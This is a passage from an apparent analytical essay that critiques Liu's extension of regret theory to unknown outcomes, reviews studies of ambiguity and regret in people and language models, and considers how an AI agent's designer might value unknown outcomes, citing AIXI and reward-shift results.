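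Two other reversals occurred when the second option included an unknown outcome. In one, the students chose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and support for the second option rose from 30% to 52% when its other outcome became unknown. In the other, the same sums were losses, and a 68% majority for the second option became a 54% majority for the first. Both results go against Liu's theory. Its fear function shrinks losses as well as gains, so fear should have made the 3,000 prize less attractive and the 3,000 loss easier to accept.

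Liu labels all the majorities as statistically significant at the 0.01 level, which can't be right for the three reversed ones. Significance at that level means that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in a hundred. A share of 55% is 60 students out of 109, and if each student had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Significance at the 0.01 level requires at least 69 students, or 63%. None of the three reversed majorities reaches that, and neither do four of the other ten in the second round.

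The shift itself is harder to attribute to chance. In the main case, the number of students choosing the first gamble fell from 73 to 49. Liu doesn't report how many switched in each direction, but the split least favourable to a real effect is 60 moving to the second gamble and 36 to the first. Even then, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. So the word "unknown" probably changed some answers, but the survey can't establish that most students preferred the second gamble in the end.

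### All thirteen comparisons

In the table, a question mark stands for an outcome that was nothing in the first round and unknown in the second. The percentages are the shares of participants who chose the first option. The last two columns compare the direction of the shift with the predictions for Liu's fear function and for an expected-utility chooser who treats the unknown as some kind of loss.

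| First option | Second option | Known | Unknown | As fear predicts? | As a guessed loss predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (33%), 2,400 (66%), ? (1%) | 2,400 for sure | 48% | 46% | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 (33%), ? (67%) | 2,400 (34%), 0 (66%) | 67% | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 (80%), ? (20%) | 3,000 for sure | 44% | 42% | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 (20%), ? (80%) | 3,000 (25%), 0 (75%) | 70% | 56% | Yes | Yes |
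| 5,000 (0.1%), ? (99.9%) | 5 for sure | 53% | 51% | Yes | Yes |
| −4,000 (80%), ? (20%) | −3,000 for sure | 63% | 66% | Yes | No |
| −4,000 (20%), ? (80%) | −3,000 (25%), 0 (75%) | 32% | 37% | Yes | No |
| −5,000 (0.1%), ? (99.9%) | −5 for sure | 44% | 33% | No | Yes |
| −4,000 (20%), 0 (80%) | −3,000 (25%), ? (75%) | 32% | 54% | No | Yes |
| 2,500 (33%), 0 (67%) | 2,400 (34%), ? (66%) | 67% | 63% | No | No |
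| 4,000 (20%), 0 (80%) | 3,000 (25%), ? (75%) | 70% | 48% | No | No |
| 6,000 (45%), ? (55%) | 3,000 (90%), ? (10%) | 19% | 36% | No | No |
| 6,000 (0.1%), ? (99.9%) | 3,000 (0.2%), ? (99.8%) | 79% | 84% | No | No |

The fear function correctly predicts the direction of the shift in seven of thirteen comparisons, about what chance would produce. In four of those seven, the shift is only two or three students. The failures include all three comparisons in which only the second option had an unknown outcome, and in two of these the shift is as large as the main reversal. Across all thirteen comparisons, shifts in the predicted direction total 50 percentage points and shifts in the opposite direction total 81.

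The failure in the eighth row is especially hard to explain. Two thirds of the students chose to lose 5 for certain over the first option, which carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 5,000 and is otherwise unknown. Under the simplest fear function, 1 − p_u, the loss of 5,000 shrinks to a loss of 5, so the first option amounts to a tiny risk of losing 5, which everyone should prefer to losing 5 for certain.

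The students may also have found the second round confusing. Each of the five largest shifts brought a lopsided vote closer to an even split, as would happen if students could no longer tell which option was better and picked more or less at random. Liu had no group that answered the original questions twice, so it's impossible to say how many students would have changed their answers anyway.

### How expected utility produces the same reversal

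Liu concludes from these answers that regret theory has to be extended. But the main reversal is consistent with expected utility, because a person who maximises it can have beliefs about what the unknown outcome will be.

Suppose a student values money at its face value and expects the unknown outcome to be worth x yuan on average. The first gamble is then worth 825 + 0.67x, and the second is still worth 816. The student switches to the second if x is below −9/0.67, or about −13.4. An expected loss of slightly more than 13 yuan, less than 1% of a month's living costs, is therefore enough to make the student switch. Such a small loss is enough because the two gambles were almost equally good to begin with.

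The last column of the table applies the same idea to every comparison. If the unknown counts as a loss of any size, an option becomes less attractive when the unknown replaces an outcome of nothing, whatever the shape of the utility function. This prediction is also right seven times out of thirteen, and the shifts it gets right add up to 75 points, against 56 for those it gets wrong. It does slightly better than the fear function and adds only a pessimistic guess about the unknown to expected utility.

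It doesn't explain the survey well either. A student with the same utility function would have switched to the 3,000 gamble when its alternative became unknown only if they expected a gain of more than about 67 yuan, and no single guess would make that student switch in the main case too. Students may have guessed differently from one another or from one question to the next, but Liu didn't ask what they imagined.

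The experiment would have been a much better test if it had asked each student which known sum is exactly as good as a wholly unknown outcome, then offered the gambles again with that sum in place of "unknown". An expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way both times. For someone with Liu's fear function, a wholly unknown outcome is worth nothing, so the substitution would restore the original gamble and the prize would regain its full value. Only this second result would show that the unknown lowers the value of an option's known outcomes, which is the part of the theory that expected utility rules out.

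The common ratio effect is stronger evidence against expected utility because Kahneman and Tversky stated every outcome and probability, so participants' answers could not be explained by their own assumptions about missing information.

### Other kinds of preference reversal

Most economists use "preference reversal" to mean a conflict between choosing and pricing. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker looked for the same conflict when the odds are unknown.

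In one experiment, 59 econometrics students in Rotterdam chose between two urns, a setup the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. One urn held 20 red and 20 black balls, and the other held 40 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Each student named a colour and chose an urn to draw from, with a prize of €50 for a match. On the same sheet, the students wrote down the most they would pay for a draw from each urn.

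Of the 59 students, 22 chose the unknown urn. Half of these 22 said they would pay more for the known urn, which they had just rejected. Only two would pay more for the urn they had chosen, and the other nine gave equal prices. None of the 37 who chose the known urn priced the unknown one higher. Two further experiments, in which the prices as well as the choices could count for real money, gave similar results. Across all three experiments, 54 people chose the unknown urn, and 26 of them priced the known one higher.

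Trautmann and colleagues attribute the reversals to loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. A person who names a price thinks about paying it and winning nothing, a loss that doesn't arise when the person just picks an urn. The reversals disappeared in an experiment that removed this effect. The researchers conclude that prices overstate how much people dislike unknown odds.

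Suppose a designer wants an agent to treat unknowns as its users would. Asking users what they would pay to avoid an unknown would lead to a more cautious agent than observing the same users' choices. Liu's survey avoids this problem because it used only choices, but it therefore provides little information about how strongly the students felt.

In a third sense, a preference reversal is a change of plan over time, as when someone decides to turn down a bet and later accepts it without having learned anything new. Critics of regret-averse agents often bring up this kind of inconsistency, but Liu's survey does not measure it, because the options changed between the first and second sets of answers.

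### The record of regret theory itself

For Liu's extension to be useful, regret theory itself should be accurate. The theory's central assumption is that Q is convex, and the measurements in Rotterdam supported it. In the version Bleichrodt and colleagues published in 2010, the first of two measurements found that Q was convex for 37 students and concave for 4 under one criterion, and convex for 30 and concave for 10 under another.

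Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, repeated the procedure online with 1,004 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A third imagined choosing between treatments for a rare disease, a third made hypothetical choices about money, and a third made choices about money that could affect their pay. The researchers kept 312 participants after removing those who failed questions about the instructions, chose options that were plainly worse, or gave answers that no increasing Q could produce.

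They classified each person's Q in two ways. First, they measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a convex function because the curve sags below a straight line between its ends. By this measure, 181 people had a convex Q and 131 a concave one. Second, they made 20 comparisons between the slopes of different parts of the curve and classified it as convex if the slope rose in at least 14 of them. By this measure, 51 were convex, 84 were concave and 177 could not be classified.

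The group-level results looked more favourable to regret theory. A curve fitted to the median answers was convex in all three conditions, although one fitted to the mean answers was not clearly different from a straight line in any of them. Andersson and colleagues also included a question on which anyone who follows regret theory should clearly prefer one option, and 66 of the 312 people preferred the other. Only 138 people (44%) both passed this test and had a convex Q by the area measure, as the theory requires. With the slope measure and a much more lenient threshold, only 67 people (21.5%) met both requirements.

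These percentages probably make regret theory look worse than it is. Regret theory and expected utility predict the same answer to the extra question, whatever the shape of Q, so the 66 people who failed it either violated both theories or weren't concentrating. Someone with a straight Q who made a few mistakes could also be classified as convex or concave. The Rotterdam result did not hold in this larger and more varied sample, with or without real money, which removes much of the reason for assuming that most people have a convex Q. The study doesn't, however, show that most have a concave one.

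A different kind of test avoids measuring Q. Suppose a three-sided die determines what two options pay. On rolls of 1, 2 and 3, option A pays 10, 20 and 30, while option B pays 20, 30 and 10.

| Die shows | Option A | Option B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Both options give an equal chance of 10, 20 or 30, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent. A regret-averse person prefers A, because with a convex Q one advantage of 20 counts for more than two of 10. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2023) used choices of this type, where the options had identical odds and differed only in how their payoffs lined up. According to Andersson and colleagues, Loewenfeld and Zheng found no support for regret theory, either in a laboratory with Chinese students or online with a more representative Chinese sample. If anything, the answers suggested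 a concave Q.

The design also rules out the event-splitting effect that Starmer and Sugden found. In the die example, each option has three equally likely outcomes, so neither gains from having an event split.

A defender of the theory could reply that people anticipate regret only when they expect to learn what the rejected option would have paid, and that many experiments never tell them. The evidence on this is mixed. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) confirmed the Rotterdam finding among students who received no feedback, but feedback changed other students' attitudes in a way the paper's theory had not predicted. Loewenfeld and Zheng found that feedback made no significant difference.

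Some people seem to be regret-averse in Loomes and Sugden's sense, but the later studies give little reason to think most are. Liu's survey can't help settle this because its main reversal doesn't depend on regret.

### Language models and unknown odds

Many AI agents now run on large language models, which learn from human writing and could have picked up human attitudes to the unknown from it. Several research teams have given these models the questions that psychologists put to people.

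In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families to choose between two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn, for example $30. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mixture almost every time. In the three experiments by Trautmann and colleagues, between 63% and 80% of people chose the known urn.

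A rate near 100% shows that the model chooses the known urn consistently, but it does not measure how much the model would give up to avoid the unknown one. An agent that gives red a 50% chance in the unknown urn values the two urns equally, so it can break the tie in favour of the known urn every time and still maximise expected utility. The rate therefore does not establish that these models are much more averse to ambiguity than people are, although Tak and colleagues describe the result as far stronger than typical human levels. To measure the strength of the aversion, the experimenters would have to make the known urn slightly worse, say with 22 red balls out of 50, and see whether the model still chose it.

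The fixed winning colour also makes the models' choices harder to interpret. In Rotterdam, the students picked their own colour, so they had no reason to suspect that someone had filled the unknown urn with the losing colour. In the models' version, red always won, so a model that picks the known urn may be averse to ambiguity, or it may estimate that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls.

In the version of Olmo3 trained to follow instructions without reasoning first, choices depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, which made the model seem neutral between the urns. Averages near 50%, including those in Liu's survey, can therefore come from choosers who are indifferent or from choosers who are not responding to the question at all.

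The researchers also tried to change the models' mood. In human studies, sadness weakens the aversion to ambiguity. One Qwen3 model chose the known urn less often when the researchers altered its internal activity to resemble sadness, but slightly more often when they described the sadness in the prompt. Because the direction of the effect depended on how the sadness was induced, the model's attitude to ambiguity is a poor basis for deciding how an agent should treat unknown risks.

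### Language models and regret

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested regret theory on language models more directly. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles, each in a gain version and a loss version. One pair, a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96, is Liu's main pair with the payoffs divided by 25 and no unknown outcome. The researchers sometimes stated the odds and sometimes showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which is closer to what an agent finds in its records.

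The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost as an agent maximising expected money would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were less consistent and changed their answers depending on the order of the options or whether they were worded as gains or losses. All the leading models moved away from maximising expected money when they saw past payoffs instead of stated odds, and the conversational ones moved much further.

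The team then fitted prospect theory and a regret model to the answers. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give probabilities the wrong weight. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual choices when the odds were stated.

| Chooser | Prospect theory | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
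| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | −0.26 |
| People | 0.79 | −0.24 |

The regret model did worse in every row, and even worse when the choosers saw past payoffs. However, regret theory with a linear Q is the same as expected utility, so a flexible enough version should have fitted GPT-5.1 almost perfectly. For all seven AI models and for the people, one of the regret model's three parameters was stuck at the lowest value the researchers allowed. The poor results may therefore come from the formula or from the fitting procedure. They still show that this version of regret theory doesn't help predict what the AI models choose, at least on three pairs of gambles.

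Regret is supposed to influence choices through anticipated feelings, and language models readily describe such feelings when asked. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They also had nine of the models choose between gambles and sure amounts. The models rated winning and losing in general, without comparing the outcome to a rejected option, so the study tests anticipated feeling and only indirectly tests regret.

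Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they saw one outcome at a time. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated the larger gains about +50 and equally large losses about −26. But the asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices. Five of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Marks and Vollberg also built a formula that uses a model's own ratings to predict its choices, for the two models they studied most closely. It did not reliably predict choices better than formulas based on money alone.

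The ratings also depended on the prompt's format. When the same two models rated many outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the sums, and the preference for gains vanished or slightly reversed. If a designer tried to build regret into an agent by asking it how bad each mistake would feel, the ratings would vary with the format of the question and might have little to do with what the agent then did. Marks and Vollberg note that such ratings are not evidence that a model feels anything.

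Other work on regret in language models is about apologies. In *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers lead a model into a false answer, show it the true evidence and study the regret it then expresses. This regret comes after the mistake, whereas regret theory is about the regret people anticipate before they choose.

An auction would be a better test of anticipated regret. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) adapts one that Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok ran with human bidders in 2008. Language models bid against two computerised opponents and get feedback after every ten auctions. Some learn only how much profit they missed by bidding too low, while others also learn how much they overpaid when they won. If bidders anticipate regret, those who expect to hear about overpaying should bid less. But the original experiment was published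 many years ago, so a model that bid less might be repeating a finding from its training data.

Studies like these can help a company predict what a particular model will do in a particular format before giving it control of a server. They can't set the standard for what the model ought to do, partly because its behaviour changes so much with training. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences and found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave the answer most people give on one question, and Claude 3 Opus did so on four. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested later had moved towards maximising expected money instead. If a model's own choices were the standard, the right attitude to risk would have changed within about two years because companies changed how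 they train their models.

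## What value should an unknown outcome get?

An agent's designer has to decide how it should treat an unknown outcome, because students' answers and language models' habits can't settle that. The decision implies a value for the outcome, even if the designer never writes one down. If the server agent minimises expected cost and changes the setting, it is acting as if the unknown damage averaged less than the break-even figure of about $67,000, whereas restarting the machine implies a higher average.

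Liu sets the value at zero, which means no damage on a scale of money lost. Changing the setting then costs nothing whether or not the old program reads it, and it beats the restart by $2,000 in every state. The fear function doesn't change this result because it multiplies the known outcome, which is also zero, so Liu's agent would change the setting even if the chance of an unknown outcome were 99%.

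### Two reasons for zero

Liu gives two reasons for setting the value at zero. First, a person facing something completely unknown feels extreme fear, which reduces the value of the situation to nothing. Second, zero can be understood as the mean of the possible good and bad outcomes. These reasons don't fit together well. If the good and bad outcomes cancel out, the unknown outcome is neutral, but extreme fear should put its value well below neutral.

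The averaging argument also relies on a prior, which is a probability distribution that a chooser adopts before seeing any evidence. To get a mean of zero, the chooser has to believe that the good possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, exactly offset the bad ones. Someone who knew nothing about the outcome would have little reason to believe this. The possibilities also have to balance in utility, not just in money. Suppose a student has 2,500 yuan, values wealth at its square root, and thinks the unknown outcome is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of 900 yuan. The gain would add about 8.3 to the student's utility and the loss would subtract 10, so the mean change is about −0.85.

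In the cancer example, zero is the utility of immediate death, and every listed outcome is worth more. An unknown consequence of surgery could average zero only if it might leave the patient in a condition worse than death. Health economists recognise such conditions. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) explains and criticises their practice of giving negative values to time spent in states that the public considers worse than being dead, so that extending a life in such a state counts as a loss. But it is hard to believe that the chance of ending up in such a state would offset all the better outcomes that might follow from an operation on the larynx.

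### One patient, two scales

An expected-utility maximiser can put the zero anywhere, because adding a constant to every utility raises all options equally. The 1982 version of regret theory uses only differences in utility, so the constant cancels out there too. Health economists can therefore choose the zero by convention. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* describes giving death the value 0 as a common practice that is convenient partly because it avoids adding up an endless stream of utility from being dead. *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, a study of well-being scales, puts zero at the worst state its questionnaires describe and leaves open where death falls.

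Suppose an economist subtracts 1 from each of the patient's utilities, so that full health is 0 and immediate death is −1. Surgery is then worth −0.5 if the cancer stays away and −0.73 if it returns, and radiotherapy is worth −0.3 or −0.72. Without unknown outcomes, Ψ is still −0.0065, and the patient chooses radiotherapy. The table compares the two scales when surgery has a 10% chance of an unknown consequence and v(p_u) = 1 − p_u.

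| Surgery | Radiotherapy | Probability | Difference (death = 0) | Probability × cube | Difference (full health = 0) | Probability × cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | No recurrence | 0.165 | −0.250 | −0.00258 | −0.150 | −0.00056 |
| No recurrence | Recurrence | 0.385 | 0.170 | 0.00189 | 0.270 | 0.00758 |
| Recurrence | No recurrence | 0.105 | −0.457 | −0.01002 | −0.357 | −0.00478 |
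| Recurrence | Recurrence | 0.245 | −0.037 | −0.00001 | 0.063 | 0.00006 |
| Unknown | No recurrence | 0.030 | −0.700 | −0.01029 | 0.300 | 0.00081 |
| Unknown | Recurrence | 0.070 | −0.280 | −0.00154 | 0.720 | 0.02613 |
| Total | | | | −0.0225 | | +0.0292 |

The unknown consequence counts further against surgery when death is set at zero, but leads the patient to choose surgery when full health is set at zero. Most of the change comes from the last row, where the unknown consequence now has the same value as a complete cure and is 0.72 better than a recurrence after radiotherapy.

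The fear function has the same problem, even if the unknown consequence gets a consistent value. Suppose that consequence is as bad as death on both scales, so that it is worth −1 on the second. Without fear, the total is −0.0174 on either scale. Adding fear of what surgery might do lowers the total to −0.0225 on the first scale, as expected. On the second, it makes surgery look better by raising the total to −0.0095, because multiplying a negative utility by 0.9 raises it.

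The general formula is short. Write v_f and v_g for the fear factors of the two options, and add a constant c to every utility. In a state where both outcomes are known, the difference becomes

v_f u(f) − v_g u(g) + c(v_f − v_g).

The last term disappears only if the two factors are equal. In a state where only f's outcome is unknown, the difference is −v_g(u(g) + c), which depends on c unless v_g is zero.

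Liu's proof of the extended theory uses a result from ordinary regret theory that au + c represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any c. Liu treats the fear function as one such replacement for u, but in the extended theory, changing c can reverse the choice.

### Attraction to the unknown among losses

When every known outcome is bad, the model makes the unknown attractive. Suppose an agent can accept a sure loss of 10 or take a gamble with a 50% chance of losing 12 and a 50% chance of an unknown outcome. With v(0.5) = 0.5, the loss of 12 counts as a loss of 6 and the unknown counts as 0. The gamble is better by 4 in one state and by 10 in the other, so the agent takes it whatever the shape of Q. The gamble would still be better in both states if the known loss were 19. The calculation doesn't include the true size of the unknown loss, so the agent would take the gamble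 even if that loss were a million.

More fear makes the gamble look even better. If v(0.5) were 0.1, the loss of 12 would count as only 1.2. An option nobody knows anything about is worth 0, which is better than any sure loss.

An agent that is failing its task could easily be in this position. Suppose it loses a point for every hour a job is late, can no longer finish on time, and has to choose between a slow method it understands and a command whose effects it can't predict. The only known outcomes are negative, so the model ranks the command higher, by a margin that grows as the job gets later. This isn't absurd as psychology, since people also sometimes gamble to escape a loss. But it is a dangerous rule for an agent, because it encourages trying things the agent doesn't understand just when its work is going badly.

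### The same zero in learning programs

AI researchers have found a similar problem with outcomes that count as zero only because nobody gave them a value. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing a vast set of computable hypotheses about its environment. In some of these hypotheses the probabilities add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that the agent behaves as if death had a reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If a designer shifts the rewards to between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome and the agent seeks it.

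*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a dangerous one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The first step's reward counts at half its value, the second's at a quarter, and so on. Always choosing safety is worth 1, and always choosing danger is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent switches to always choosing danger.

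Working programs have had this fault too. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that detect it. An agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early, and the reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. According to *DERAIL*, many programs that learn by imitating demonstrations incorrectly give the end of an episode a value of zero. They then end the episode early or prolong it, depending on the sign of the other rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a remedy in which the program explicitly learns a reward for the final state.

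The end of an episode is a known event, so these programs aren't seeking the unknown. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer parallel. A neural network that estimates the value of actions normally starts with estimates near zero, and the estimates for untried actions stay roughly there. Adding a constant b to every reward raises the true values by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. If γ is 0.99 and b is 1, the true values rise by 100, so untried actions look far worse than familiar ones and the agent keeps choosing the familiar ones. If b is −1, the true values fall by 100 and the agent explores, because untried actions now look far better.

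Sun and colleagues use this effect on purpose. In a grid where an agent had to find a distant goal, subtracting a constant from the rewards made the agent learn much faster without changing which policy was best. The mistaken zero is harmless there because the agent tries the action, sees the result and corrects its estimate. An agent can't rely on this correction if the first attempt could do permanent damage.

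### Other ways to value the unknown

We can also test the alternatives on the choice between a sure loss of 10 and the gamble, which gives equal chances of a loss of 12 and an unknown outcome. The table uses example inputs and a linear Q.

| Treatment of the unknown | What the designer supplies | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's zero and fear function | v(0.5) = 0.5 | −3 | Gamble |
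| Best estimate | A loss of 20 | −16 | Sure loss |
| Worst case | A loss of 100 | −56 | Sure loss |
| Range | A loss between 5 and 100 | −8.5 to −56 | Undecided |
| Subtracted penalty | A first guess of a loss of 5, and a penalty of 4 | −12.5 | Sure loss |
| No ranking | A default action | None | The default |

Karni and Vierø use a best estimate. In their model, an unknown outcome has its own utility, which is lower for someone who fears it and higher for someone who finds it exciting. Subtracting 1 from every utility lowers this one by 1 too, so no choice changes. In Vierø's later version, the value can differ between actions and circumstances, which would suit an agent that expects worse surprises from deleting files than from reading them.

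A person's choices reveal this value in both models, but someone has to supply it for an agent. The agent's own experience may be a poor guide, because the worst outcomes can end that experience. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of dying on its current path approaches zero the longer it survives, whatever the true risk.

Giving an unknown outcome the worst possible value also lets that value shift when a constant is added to every reward, but it requires a list of possible outcomes that includes the worst one. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating AIXI's missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next and assuming the worst continuation. In their example, the lowest possible reward is 1 per step, so catastrophe counts as no worse than safety. The dangerous policy is worth 4/3 and the safe one 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to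 −5/3 and −2, so the agent still chooses the dangerous policy. The zero point no longer affects the choice, but the agent's caution depends on how bad the worst outcome on its list is.

If the list of possible outcomes includes something terrible, an agent that reasons from the worst case may never act. Golman and colleagues warn that in many real situations such reasoning would make a person "impossibly conservative". Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

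A range is easier to defend than a single figure, and sometimes it is enough to settle the choice. Suppose there is no fear function, and the unknown consequence of surgery has a utility of x on the patient's original scale. The cubed rule favours surgery only if x is above about 0.71, slightly better than living with a normal voice. Few unexpected consequences of throat surgery would be that good, so the rule favours radiotherapy across almost any plausible range. For a patient without regret, the threshold is 0.365, which lies between the utilities of the two known results of surgery. A plausible range would probably include values both above and below that threshold, so it would not settle the choice.

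A designer who wants an agent to dislike the unknown can subtract a penalty instead of multiplying. Liu compares the fear function to the premium that people pay to avoid uncertain returns, but a premium is an amount subtracted, and it makes losses worse. The model of Golman and colleagues also works by addition: the discomfort or pleasure of thinking about an unanswered question adds to the utility of the outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for agents that learn from a fixed set of records:

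r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the reward that a learned model predicts for action a in situation s, u measures the model's uncertainty (not utility), and λ is the penalty for each unit of uncertainty. One common way to estimate u is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Adding the same constant to r for every action leaves the ranking unchanged. But the formula still needs a predicted reward and doesn't determine λ. Models trained on the same records may also agree because they all lack the same fact, as they might if none of the records mentioned the old program.

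The penalty makes sense when the agent can't collect new data. When it can, designers usually do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertain actions, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows how a penalty can lead to worse results. Its test offers one option with a known average reward of 0.5 and another that never appears in the records. With a heavy penalty, the agent stays with the known option. Without a penalty, an agent that averages over the untried option's possible values tries it briefly. This agent does slightly worse than the penalized one if the untried option is bad and clearly better if it is good. A brief trial does little harm in this test, but it could do much more if the untried option could erase a customer's data.

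An agent can also decline to rank the options. Karni and Vierø exclude from their ranking any act that assigns an unknown consequence to a state where all the available actions have known ones. If that state occurred, there would be nothing new to deliver, so nobody could settle a bet on the act, and they consider it too far-fetched that a person could have preferences about such an act. Their ranking therefore excludes an option that is unknown in every state, whereas Liu's completeness axiom requires a person to rank it. An agent without a ranking still has to act, so it needs a default, such as waiting or asking an engineer.

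### Can the status quo fix the zero?

A defender of Liu's model could reply that the zero point isn't arbitrary. In the money gambles, zero means no change in wealth, which is what a person normally gets by declining to play. If the status quo is the natural zero, subtracting 1 from the patient's utilities isn't legitimate. This reply is reasonable for choices a person can decline, but a person who faces only losses would still be drawn to the unknown outcome, because the model treats it as being as good as escaping all of them.

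The patient, however, can't keep their present health by refusing both treatments, because the cancer would still be there. Before treatment, the patient can still speak, so the status quo might be life with a normal voice, which is 0.7 on the original scale. If zero is set there, a 10% chance of an unknown outcome from surgery gives a total of +0.0035, and the patient chooses surgery. Liu sets zero at immediate death, which leads to radiotherapy, but death isn't the patient's status quo.

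Many agents are in the patient's position. Suppose that leaving the slow server alone would cost $3,000 in lost sales, and restarting it would cost $2,000. Moving the customers to a backup machine costs $1,500 with probability 0.8 and has an unknown outcome with probability 0.2. Assume that Q is linear and that v is 1 − p_u, which is 0.8 for the move.

Either the company's present position or the result of doing nothing could reasonably be called the status quo and set to zero. If zero is the present position, the restart is worth −2,000 and the move is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × (−1,500) = −960, so the agent moves the customers. If zero is the result of doing nothing, the restart is worth 1,000 and the move is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,500 = 960, so the agent restarts the server.

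The second choice of zero also has the odd effect of making the agent's decision depend on the cost of doing nothing, an option it won't take. If doing nothing would cost $2,500 instead of $3,000, the restart is worth 500 and the move 640, so the agent goes back to moving the customers. Yet the consequences of the restart and the move are the same as before, and both are still better than doing nothing.

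Inaction can also have unknown consequences. If nobody knows why the server has slowed down or what will happen if it is left alone, the result of doing nothing can't serve as the zero point. If the designer instead used another reference, such as the result of shutting the server down safely, the model would assign every unknown outcome the same value as a safe shutdown. That value is a best estimate, and the designer would need evidence for it, as for any other estimate.

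## Where the assumptions behind expected-utility agents fail

Finding the right value for an unknown outcome solves the designer's problem only if the agent should maximise expected utility. The usual argument that it should has two steps.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that assumes four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent can rank any two gambles (completeness), and its preferences are transitive. If it ranks B between A and C, it considers some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two it prefers (independence). An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had given every outcome a utility and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility. Savage later showed how to infer an agent's probabilities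 from its choices as well.

The second step is that an agent that violates these conditions can be exploited, for instance by a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it poorer. The argument continues that advanced AI should avoid exploitation, so it should act as if it maximised expected utility. Bales (2023) spells out this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and concludes that it fails, although how it fails gives some insight into how to model such systems.

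Even a sound version of the argument would not give a designer the probabilities and utilities an agent needs. The theorems derive these numbers from preferences the agent already has between all its options, but a designer needs the numbers before the agent can choose anything. Building an agent this way requires five assumptions: the list of outcomes is complete, each outcome has one precise probability, each has a known and finite utility, the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can compare any two options.

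When one of the assumptions fails, imagining that the missing input is available helps to show whether the fault lies in the principle of maximising expected utility or only in the input. The principle is at fault if it would still give a bad answer.

### A complete list of outcomes

Suppose the server agent lists two possible results of a software update: success, with probability 90%, and an automatic return to the old version, with probability 10%. An engineer then discovers that the update can also corrupt invoices. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't deal with this discovery, because it only moves probability among possibilities already on the list.

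Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how beliefs change when the list of possible outcomes grows. The probabilities of the old outcomes shrink proportionally to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the engineer gives corrupted invoices a 20% chance, success falls to 72% and the automatic return to 8%, which is still nine to one. The chooser's ranking of gambles with known odds doesn't change either.

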